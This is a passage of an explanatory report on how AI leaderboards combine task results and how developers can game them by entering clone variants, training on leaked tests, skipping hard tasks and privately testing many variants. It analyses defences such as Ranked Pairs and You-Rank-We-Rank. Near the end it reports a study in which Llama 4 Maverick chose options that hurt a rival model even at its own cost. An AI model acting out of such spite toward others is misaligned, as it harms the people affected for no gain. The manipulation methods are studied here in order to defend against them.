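The theorem covers leaderboards that build their overall order from the order on each task, such as the original version of HELM, a large set of language-model tests from Stanford, which used win rates. Mean rank and win rate both break the last condition. Ranking by majority, which puts A above B if A wins on more tasks, meets that condition but can break the first. For example, if the orders on three tasks are ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one.

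The theorem doesn't cover leaderboards that average scores, such as Artificial Analysis's index, because they use the size of each lead as well as the order of the agents. Averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. The theorem also doesn't cover a per-task ranking based on a single test, because one test counts as only one ballot.

### A weak entrant that changes the leader

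Suppose agent A beats agent B on three of five tasks and leads on mean rank, 1.4 to 1.6. B's owner then enters C, a weaker variant of B that comes third on the tasks A wins and second on the tasks B wins. A's mean rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead.

| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C enters | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B, before C enters | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
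| A, after C enters | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B, after C enters | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed. C finishes ahead of A on two tasks, which moves A down one place on each, but it never finishes ahead of B.

If A had a bigger lead, B's owner would need more variants. When A wins $a$ tasks and B wins $b$, and every variant behaves like C, B takes the lead once the number of variants exceeds

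$$\frac{a}{b} - 1$$

If A won four of the five tasks, four variants would be enough. The trick fails only if A beats B on every task.

Adding C also puts B ahead of A on win rate, by 70% to 60%, and on Bradley-Terry rating if all pairs meet equally often. It doesn't change the order of A and B under mean score, because C's scores don't enter either average. The majority result also stays the same, because A still beats B by three tasks to two and beats C by the same margin.

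Voting theorists would call B and C clones. As *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them, and a voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one never changes whether the winner comes from the group. Mean rank is not independent of clones, but a rule called Ranked Pairs is. Ranked Pairs accepts majority results in order from the most lopsided to the closest, skipping any that would create a cycle. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) contrasts Ranked Pairs with Elo ratings, which clones can distort.

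Simulations with real votes suggest that adding entrants could change the rankings on voting leaderboards. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that Bradley-Terry ratings in effect reproduce the Borda count, a voting rule that gives the same order as mean rank. They used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added up to ten copies of whichever other model helped a chosen model most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. The simulations assumed that copies performed exactly like the originals. Arena's main text leaderboard also has far more votes than the simulations used, so the same change there would take more manipulation.

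One model's presence can raise others' ranks without anyone intending it. In the original data, 42% of the models ranked at least one place higher because a particular other model was included, though not the same one in every case. The most influential, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised six models by one to three places. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain some of these shifts but not all.

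A developer can also improve its ranking by entering a copy of its own model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated this and found that one extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in categories such as coding. That figure uses the better-placed of the two copies, so part of the gain comes from having a second chance at a lucky rating.

In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues measured how often ordinary entrants change the order of two other models. They picked two models at random from a benchmark, added the others one by one and counted the changes in the pair's order. The averages below come from 50 repetitions on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. The Copeland rule ranks models by their majority wins minus their majority losses, and the harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third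 and so on.

| Rule | Changes on GLUE (30 systems) | Changes on SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Borda count (same order as mean rank) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Harmonic | 9.1 | 4.2 |

Fleisig and colleagues propose a weighting similar to the harmonic rule as a defence. Under the harmonic rule, the largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Harmonic weights seem to limit extreme cases without making the ranking stable.

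### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt were the first to measure a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its overall ranking. Their diversity score is 0 if the models rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the orders have nothing in common. To measure instability, they searched for the change that would most disturb the overall ranking without changing the order of the models on any task.

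For rank-based benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for the set of weaker models that would most disrupt the ranking if added. For score-based benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight.

Three of the seven score-based benchmarks show the range:

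| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Across the score-based benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move. The correlations were weaker for the 11 rank-based benchmarks, at 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of these 11 benchmarks, at least one model moved half the maximum distance or more.

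These are worst cases. The search could keep as little as 1% of a task's correct answers, which amounts to cutting the task's weight to a hundredth, and few people would call such a drastic change irrelevant. The results therefore measure how far a determined organiser could push a ranking, not how much it is likely to drift.

When every task ranks the agents in the same order, any sensible weights preserve that order, but when the task rankings differ, the weights determine which agent comes first. A combined ranking is therefore least reliable when the tasks are most varied, which is also when separate rankings add the most information.

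Arrow's theorem is about rules that must handle every possible set of ballots, but later work found that real results are often more orderly than that. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns that rule out cycles. One such pattern occurs if the models can be placed along a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each ballot has one favourite and ranks other models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent order, provided the number of ballots is odd, and adding a model can't change the order of two others.

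This study used data from MMLU's 57 academic subjects. Its ballots were different measurements on the same subject, such as accuracy, speed and output length, rather than different tasks. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random ballots. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most of the comparisons involved only three to five models, and cycles are more likely when there are more models.

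Average rank did worse on the same data. In 44 of the 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues found a model whose addition reversed the order of two others. In one subject, adding an old Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 models already present moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. The Llama 2 model was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of those two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped in the speed ranking.

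### Training on chosen tests

Besides entering extra models, a developer can exploit an aggregation rule by training a model on the test items of a few well-chosen tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tasks a developer would have to target under different rules.

In this analysis, a developer picks a set of tasks to train on and pays a fixed cost for each. Training raises the model's scores on only those tasks and doesn't change its rivals' scores. The developer wants the cheapest set that puts the model first. For rank-based rules, this is the same problem as bribing voters, each at a fixed price, to move one candidate up their ballots.

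Under mean score, the best strategy is simple. Let $\Delta$ be the gap to the leader's mean, $m$ the number of tasks, and $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ the possible gains from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta$$

On a leaderboard that ranks 11 models by their average score across ten tasks, a model that trails the leader by 5 points on average is 50 points behind in total. If it scores 40 out of 100 on its worst task, memorising the answers to that task would add 60 points to its total and put it first.

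Mean rank limits how much one task can contribute to the overall score. Suppose the leader is second on all ten tasks, our model is sixth on all of them, and no other model is in contention. Our model then trails by 40 places in total. Memorising one test lifts it five places on that task and pushes the leader down one, which closes the gap by six, so our model must memorise seven tests to overtake the leader.

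Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard under mean win rate and the Borda count, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives leaderboards little protection, because Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for two real benchmarks with standard optimisation software, and a cheating developer doesn't need the cheapest set.

The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to be trained on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task produces a perfect score on it. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks.

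| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | Can a new entrant reverse two other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | No |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | No |
| Majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | No, but it can produce cycles |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | Yes |

Mean score was the easiest rule to manipulate on MMLU, while median score and majority took the fewest tasks to manipulate on BIG-Bench Hard. Mean win rate took the most tasks on both benchmarks.

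The median model is usually far from first place, though, and a developer close to the top has more reason to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could lead on mean score after training on five subjects or fewer. Under majority or win rate, only the existing leader could, and it needed no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could lead on mean score after training on five tasks, compared with 22 on win rate and 15 under majority. Majority was therefore harder to manipulate than win rate among the strongest contenders on that benchmark.

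Assuming perfect scores may also make mean score look easier to rig than it is. If a leaked test added only 10 points in the ten-task example, our model would need five leaked tests instead of one to lead on mean score. It would still need seven under mean rank, if 10 points were enough to come first on a task. Training on leaked tests may also harm performance on other tasks, which would make every rule harder to rig.

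Of the four rules, win rate is the hardest to rig by memorising tests, but it is the only one that a weak entrant can exploit. HELM's organisers first chose win rate because their tests used different units. In 2025 they used mean score for a new version, partly because win rates depend on which other models are present. Win rate is the better choice when test items are public and the field is fixed, because memorised answers are then the greater threat. When test items are secret and entry is open, extra models are the greater threat, so another rule is better.

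### Skipping hard tasks

Some developers don't submit results for every task. If the organiser averages only over the tasks a model attempted, leaving out a hard task can raise the model's rank.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean over attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 80 | 80 | 80 | skipped | 80 |
| Agent Q | 82 | 82 | 82 | 50 | 74 |

P ranks first, even though Q beats it on every task both attempted and only Q attempted task 4, the hard one. If P had attempted task 4 and scored 20, its mean would have been 65. Under this rule, developers can raise an agent's mean by skipping any task on which they expect it to score below its average on the rest.

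Comparing two models only on the tasks they share would put Q ahead, but a model could then improve its ranking by skipping tasks it would lose. In the earlier example with A and B, before C enters, if B skipped two of the three tasks that A wins, it would beat A by two tasks to one.

Rofin and colleagues found a real case in which an incomplete entry won. VALUE, a video-understanding benchmark, had human results for only six of its 11 tasks. The majority-based rules skipped the missing scores and ranked humans first. Humans may well have deserved first place, but the ranking doesn't show how they would have done on the other five tasks.

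The same team deleted up to 20% of scores at random and found that the Copeland rule produced the most stable rankings on GLUE and SuperGLUE. Developers who skip tasks to rank higher don't choose those tasks at random, so this stability wouldn't necessarily protect a leaderboard from such gaming.

Incomplete entries are common on at least one agent leaderboard. Huang counted 44 public submissions to tau2-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service. Of these, 34 covered retail, 33 airlines and 33 telecoms, but only 18 covered banking. Submitters may have left banking out for innocent reasons, such as the cost of running more tests, and the counts don't show that anyone gained a place by doing so.

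Missing results don't always change the ranking. In another dataset that Huang examined, one of four agents had no results on a group of visual web tasks. Comparing the agents only on the benchmarks that all four had results for, weighted equally, lowered every agent's score but did not change the ranking.

Counting a skipped task as zero removes the incentive to skip, since any attempt scores at least as well. But it treats a missing result as a complete failure, which can be unfair to a model that nobody has had time to test.

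### When is first place established?

Manipulation is easier when models' scores are so close that a tiny change can move a model several places. A rank interval, which is a model's range of plausible ranks, shows how close the models are. Arena's rank spread is one example. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) calculates rank intervals for each task and for the whole leaderboard.

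For a single task, they compare each model with every other on the same test items and correct for the number of comparisons. With $M$ models,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of models that are clearly better}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = M - \text{number of models that are clearly worse}$$

Suppose the top scorer among ten models is clearly better than only six of the others. Its rank interval runs from 1st to 4th, and its first place would be established only if it were clearly better than all nine.

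Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 15 language models on MMLU. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the data couldn't separate any of them, so a published ranking for that subject would have put one model first without good evidence that it was the best.

The overall interval instead estimates where the model would rank on a new task of the same general kind. To calculate it, Neuhof and Benjamini sort the best ranks from all the task intervals and cut off the most extreme ones, then do the same with the worst ranks. In their main examples, they cut off about a quarter at each end. The resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the model's true rank on a new task only 45% of the time, and a stronger guarantee would require a wider interval.

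A wide overall interval can mean that each task has too little data or that the model is good at some tasks and bad at others. On TabArena, which compares methods for predicting from tables of data, the leading methods RealMLP and CatBoost had identical overall intervals. But RealMLP's ranks were more precise when predicting a number, and CatBoost's were more precise when predicting one of several categories. The task intervals are more useful to someone who knows which kind of problem they have.

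The overall interval describes a typical new task, so it can't show which entry has the highest average. To find that, the organiser has to compare the combined scores and allow for uncertainty. When Huang tested each pair of top-ten entries on SWE-bench Verified separately, five of the 45 pairs had a stable winner. After correcting for testing all 45 pairs at once, none did, so the data didn't establish a first place by that standard.

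The reliability of rank intervals also depends on how they are calculated. In simulations with tied models, a common method that repeatedly resamples the data captured the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's method. Neuhof and Benjamini also recalculated Arena's rank spreads for 45 models. About half of their intervals matched Arena's and the others were wider, so some of Arena's spreads may understate the uncertainty.

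Rank intervals of this kind require results from every model on every task, so they can't fix a leaderboard where developers skip tasks. They also don't detect contamination, since a model that has memorised a test can have a high score and a narrow interval.

A model's rank would be easiest to manipulate when many rivals are rated just above it. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, the number of rivals up to 50 rating points above a model was one of the best predictors of how far added models could lift it. When many ratings are this close, a small change can move a model many places, even though the data may not support any particular order.

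## How do rankings distort the choice among model variants?

When models' scores are close, luck can decide which one ranks first, and a developer that tests several variants has several chances to be lucky. This matters inside a lab even before a model enters a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes how developers typically end development with several candidates that are about equally good overall but do best on different tasks. Benchmark scores can then decide which one the developer releases.

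### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a lab has ten equally good variants, each of which would average 1,200 points over unlimited testing. A single test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 1,215 on average. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but picking the highest favours the variant with the luckiest error. If the lab tests the winner again on fresh questions, its expected score is 1,200.

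The more variants a lab tests, the more the winning score overstates the winner's ability, though each extra variant adds less to the overstatement than the one before.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 20 | 18.7 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

Real variants differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and $\sigma$ that of the test's random error. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of $N$ variants leads a typical one by an average of

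$$m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $m_N$ is the average highest value in $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.54 for ten draws. The real share of the lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10, the best of ten variants leads by 21.8 points, of which half is ability and half is luck. The lab does get a better model by choosing this way, but the winning score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

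### How selection affects unmeasured properties

Choosing by score can also make an unmeasured property worse. In the multitask model, competitors neglect unmeasured work because they move effort elsewhere. Selection can do similar harm without any change in effort, because the lab is only choosing among variants it already has. The average change in an unmeasured property $u$ is

$$\Delta u = \rho\, m_N\, \tau_u$$

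where $\tau_u$ is the property's standard deviation among the variants and $\rho$ is its correlation with the benchmark score.

Suppose a benchmark's graders favour long answers but the lab's customers want concise ones. If conciseness has a standard deviation of 10 points across variants and a correlation of −0.5 with the benchmark score, the top scorer among ten variants will be, on average, 7.7 points less concise than a typical variant. The top scorer among 50 will be 11.2 points less concise, so a longer search does more harm. If the correlation is zero, selection leaves conciseness unchanged on average, and if it is positive, selection improves it.

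Models that are strong at one task tend to be strong at others, which suggests that $\rho$ is often positive. But variants of one model have similar general ability, so the differences between them may mostly come from trade-offs the lab made in tuning them.

As a small example, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three variants of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying how much of the training data came from Arena. They then tested the variants on MMLU and on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge instead of human voters to assess answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

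| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

A lab that chose by ArenaHard would pick the third variant, which scores slightly lower than the first on MMLU, though the difference is small enough to be noise. Because the ArenaHard win rate more than doubled without any gain on MMLU, a lab that looked only at ArenaHard could easily overestimate how much its model had improved in general.

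### One variant for all benchmarks, or one for each

A lab that reports five benchmarks can choose the variant with the best average, or it can quote the highest score that any variant got on each benchmark. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark, the highest score on each benchmark will be, on average, 15.4 points too high. The best variant's average will be only 6.9 points too high, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel.

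Enough testing would remove both errors, but quoting different variants for different benchmarks misleads readers even when every score is exact. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on each benchmark and are uncorrelated between benchmarks. The table shows average scores over the five benchmarks, in points above a typical variant.

| What the lab does | Average it reports | Average of the model it releases |
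|---|---|---|
| Reports and releases the variant with the best average | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Reports the best score on each benchmark, releases the winner of benchmark 1 | 15.4 | 3.1 |

The lab could instead release all five winners under separate names. This would be honest and would suit users who switch models between tasks. It could also limit the damage to unmeasured properties. If only benchmark 1 rewards long answers, with the same correlation of −0.5, its winner is 7.7 points less concise than a typical variant, while the other four winners are no less concise on average. If the lab releases only the variant with the best average, every user gets a model that is 3.4 points less concise.

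Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick using a variant tuned for one kind of ranking. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth after an adjustment for length and formatting, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd a week after the launch. Many models on the leaderboard had similar scores, so the difference in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality.

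LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving Llama 4. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and they often used emoticons. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies.

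More votes would not have removed a difference caused by customisation. The practice may also have gone beyond LMArena. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

### Private testing on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased variants under code names and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues tried to count the variants each company was testing. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons in which they asked each anonymous model who had made it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

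"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 43 private variants to Meta, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the vision leaderboard. It attributed ten to Google, seven to Amazon, three to OpenAI and none to academic labs. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Meta's count may not be typical, since the counting period covered the run-up to the Llama 4 launch.

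Singh and colleagues could not see how the private variants had scored, so they entered some of Cohere's models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. A developer that could publish only the better rating would still benefit from that gap.

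Singh and colleagues also estimated what a longer search could achieve. On Arena's scale, a rating based on $n$ votes has a random error with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, they calculate that the best rating would be about 18 points too high. Their formula is an approximation that runs high for so few variants, and the exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14. When they simulated variants that really differed, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points.

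### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that luck gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's reviewers objected to an earlier simulated estimate of 100 points. They argued that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

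The note is right that the gain mixes luck with real voter preference. If testing 20 variants with 3,000 votes each produces a 50-point gain, the formula for the winner's lead implies that only about 3 of those points come from luck, and the other 47 come from choosing a variant that Arena's voters prefer.

The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive. That is reasonable if people vote for the answers that best meet their needs. But if voters reward length and formatting for their own sake, private testing helps developers find the variant that exploits this most.

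If Arena pools votes from before and after the release, the overstatement due to luck shrinks only gradually. An 11-point overstatement from 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 more votes and to 1 point after 30,000 more. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove it immediately.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants, while the stronger family had only one entry. LMArena replied that every developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only by asking the organisers in late 2024. Even if the same rules apply to everyone,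 large developers have an advantage because they can afford to train more variants.

Testing many variants also gives a developer more data. Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it had three variants there instead of one. These prompts can help the developer prepare for later tests, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

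After the dispute, LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) marks any model that its developer tested anonymously before release as "preliminary", but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the mark.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the problem that arose with Maverick. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw an unreleased one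 during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

### Entering copies in public

The simulations with public copies showed that a developer can also benefit from extra variants without hiding any. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* also determines when copying benefits a developer.

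In its theory, votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the same number of votes for every pair of models. Each developer cares about coming first on several leaderboards, such as those for all models, for open-weight models (which anyone can download) and for cheap models. Developer $i$ gives leaderboard $L$ an importance of $\nu_i(L)$, and these weights add up to 1. Its payoff is

$$u_i = \sum_{L} \nu_i(L) \times \begin{cases}1 & \text{if one of its models is first on } L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

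An extra copy of a model collects its own votes, which gives the model a second chance at a high rating. The copy also competes with every other model, which can shift their ratings, much as adding a weak entrant can change the leader under mean rank. The paper proves that this shift is small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

Entering a copy of a model helps its developer when the model has a real chance of winning leaderboards the developer cares about and the developer has a real chance of losing them. It doesn't help if the model is certain to win or has no chance. The advantage comes from luck in the votes, so it would disappear with unlimited votes unless the models were exactly equal.

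If $n$ developers have equally good models and one of them enters $k$ copies, its chance of coming first is

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With ten developers, five copies raise that chance from 10% to 36%.

The paper's remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires developers to rank their own models. The leaderboard fits ratings as usual, then lowers any model's rating that is higher than the rating of a model its developer ranked above it:

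$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were rated 1069 and 1052. If Cohere had ranked the higher-rated copy first, those ratings would have stayed the same. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would have ended up at 1052. Cohere could not have known in advance which copy would get the higher rating, so the better of its two ratings would have averaged 1060.5, the same as for a single entry. The leaderboard doesn't need to detect copies.

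Some advantage can remain because a copy still affects other models' ratings. The paper proves that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The limit on that gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would roughly halve it. The result holds even if developers rank their own models wrongly. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, copies brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still gained up to about two places.

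The rule can't increase the largest error in any rating if developers rank their models correctly, but a wrong ranking can keep a good model's rating too low no matter how many votes it receives. In a second version of the rule, the leaderboard ignores a developer's order when the votes clearly separate two of its models.

### When a developer values several leaderboards

A developer that cares about more than one leaderboard may have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can win overall, but the open-weight model could win the open-weight leaderboard, where the best rival is rated 1,300. By luck, the closed model is rated 1,290 and the open-weight model 1,310.

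If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, the rule lowers the open model's score to 1,290, and the open model loses the open-weight leaderboard. If the developer dishonestly ranks the open model first, the open model keeps its 1,310 points and wins. The developer loses nothing by lying, because the closed model would not have won any leaderboard either way.

The paper solves this by applying the correction separately on each leaderboard. The closed model doesn't appear on the open-weight leaderboard, so it can't lower the open model's rating there. The paper proves that a developer that enters each model once then has no reason to misreport, however few votes there are. But two models can appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse users.

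These leaderboards rank different groups of models by the same underlying quality. A developer's best model for coding may not be its best for writing, so with leaderboards for different tasks, the developer would probably have to submit a separate ranking of its models for each task.

The rule also assumes that developers enter all their models before the voting starts. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter a copy of a model, wait for its rating, then add another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until one got a high rating by chance. Private testing isn't a problem under this rule if the public rating uses only votes cast after the testing, and it could help developers rank their own models accurately.

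### More rankings, more winners

Separate rankings also give developers more chances to come first by luck. With 20 equally good entrants, each has a 5% chance of topping a single ranking. If there are five independent rankings, the chance of topping at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

On average, between four and five of the 20 entrants could truthfully advertise a first place, although all are equally good. A developer can increase its chances further by entering extra copies, as the next table shows for a developer with 19 equally good rivals.

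| Copies entered | Chance of topping one ranking | Chance of topping at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 3 | 14% | 52% |
| 5 | 21% | 69% |

Real rankings usually agree in part, so a model's chance of topping at least one increases less in practice. If all five always gave the same order, that chance would stay at 5%. When models' abilities really differ between tasks, some of the extra first places go to models that are the best at those tasks.

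On a voting leaderboard, however, each category rests on fewer votes. If a model's 3,000 votes are split equally among five categories, the standard deviation of the random error in its score is 6.3 points overall but 14.2 in each category. The highest-scoring of ten identical variants would then be overrated by 22 points in a category, compared with 10 points in the overall ranking. In the simulations in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, copies likewise helped most in categories such as coding and multi-turn conversation, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much less in the overall text ranking.

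## Do AI agents react to their rank as people do?

People who see that they rank badly may put more effort into the ranked task or get discouraged and stop. An AI agent taking a benchmark usually has no rank to react to, because the evaluator works out the ranking after the agent's session ends. A ranking can still change how agents behave, because developers see it and act on it.

### Three routes from a ranking to behaviour

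A ranking can affect AI agents in three ways. An agent may read its rank in its context, the text it receives while it works. A developer may train an agent with a reward that depends on how its answers rank, or may test several variants and keep the ones that rank well. Only an agent that reads its rank can react to it as a person does, but training and selection have an effect even if no agent ever sees a ranking.

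The main reasons people respond to rankings have different counterparts in each case.

| Human mechanism | Agent reads its rank | Developer trains on rank | Developer keeps top variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The agent may imitate people who care about status | The reward takes the place of status | Only the developer seeks status |
| Discouragement | The agent may stop trying or take more risks | Training stalls if the agent always loses | The developer may give up on a ranking it can't win |
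| Cost of effort | The user or developer pays, unless the agent has a budget | The reward has to include a cost | The developer pays for extra variants |

Agents differ most from people in whether effort on one task leaves less for another. The finance professionals had two minutes for all their puzzles, so time spent on one task was lost to the other. An agent that gets a fresh session for each problem can work hard on the first and still have as much time for the second. It has to divide its effort only if its designer sets a single limit on time or tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for several tasks.

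Selection doesn't require any reaction. In the earlier example, customers got less concise answers only because of which variant the lab picked.

### Agents that learn they are behind

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether models act enviously when a rival does better. Each of eight models chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It then learned that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. Finally, it learned which option its rival had supposedly picked and could change again. The team ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of options, one of which was:

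| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

An agent should pick A if its only goal is to maximize its own points, and D if its only goal is to maximize its lead, even though D earns it six fewer points than A.

The models differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that hurt its rival badly, even when those options also left it worse off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked B regardless of what it learned, so its position made no difference to its choice. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to the rival's move.

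The models' choices are more informative than the paper's labels for them. With another set of options, Mistral Small and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reliably picked B, but the paper describes Mistral as cooperative and Claude as maximising its relative advantage, largely because the two models gave different reasons. One of the three envy measures is also reversed. It is meant to show how strongly a model prioritises its own points, but its formula gives zero to a model that takes as many points as it can.

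In the points game, some models changed their choices when they learned about a rival, and others didn't. The game had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have chosen differently.

### A race against people's records

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models and people play a game in which two players act as companies racing to develop AI. Domingos and Han designed the game for an experiment with human players, and the human data are 340 of the records from that experiment.

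In each round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5, and unsafe development also pays more in that round. After the fifth round, and after each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending. The company that is further ahead then wins 100 points, but may lose everything it has earned. The probability of this is

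$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is 10%, 60% or 90%. If it is 60%, a winner who played unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds without any such risk.

A player who is behind has good reason to take risks even without caring about status, because unsafe play is the only way to catch up and the penalty applies only to a winner. The human players did take more risks when they were behind. They also tended to copy their opponents, playing unsafe more often after an opponent had done so.

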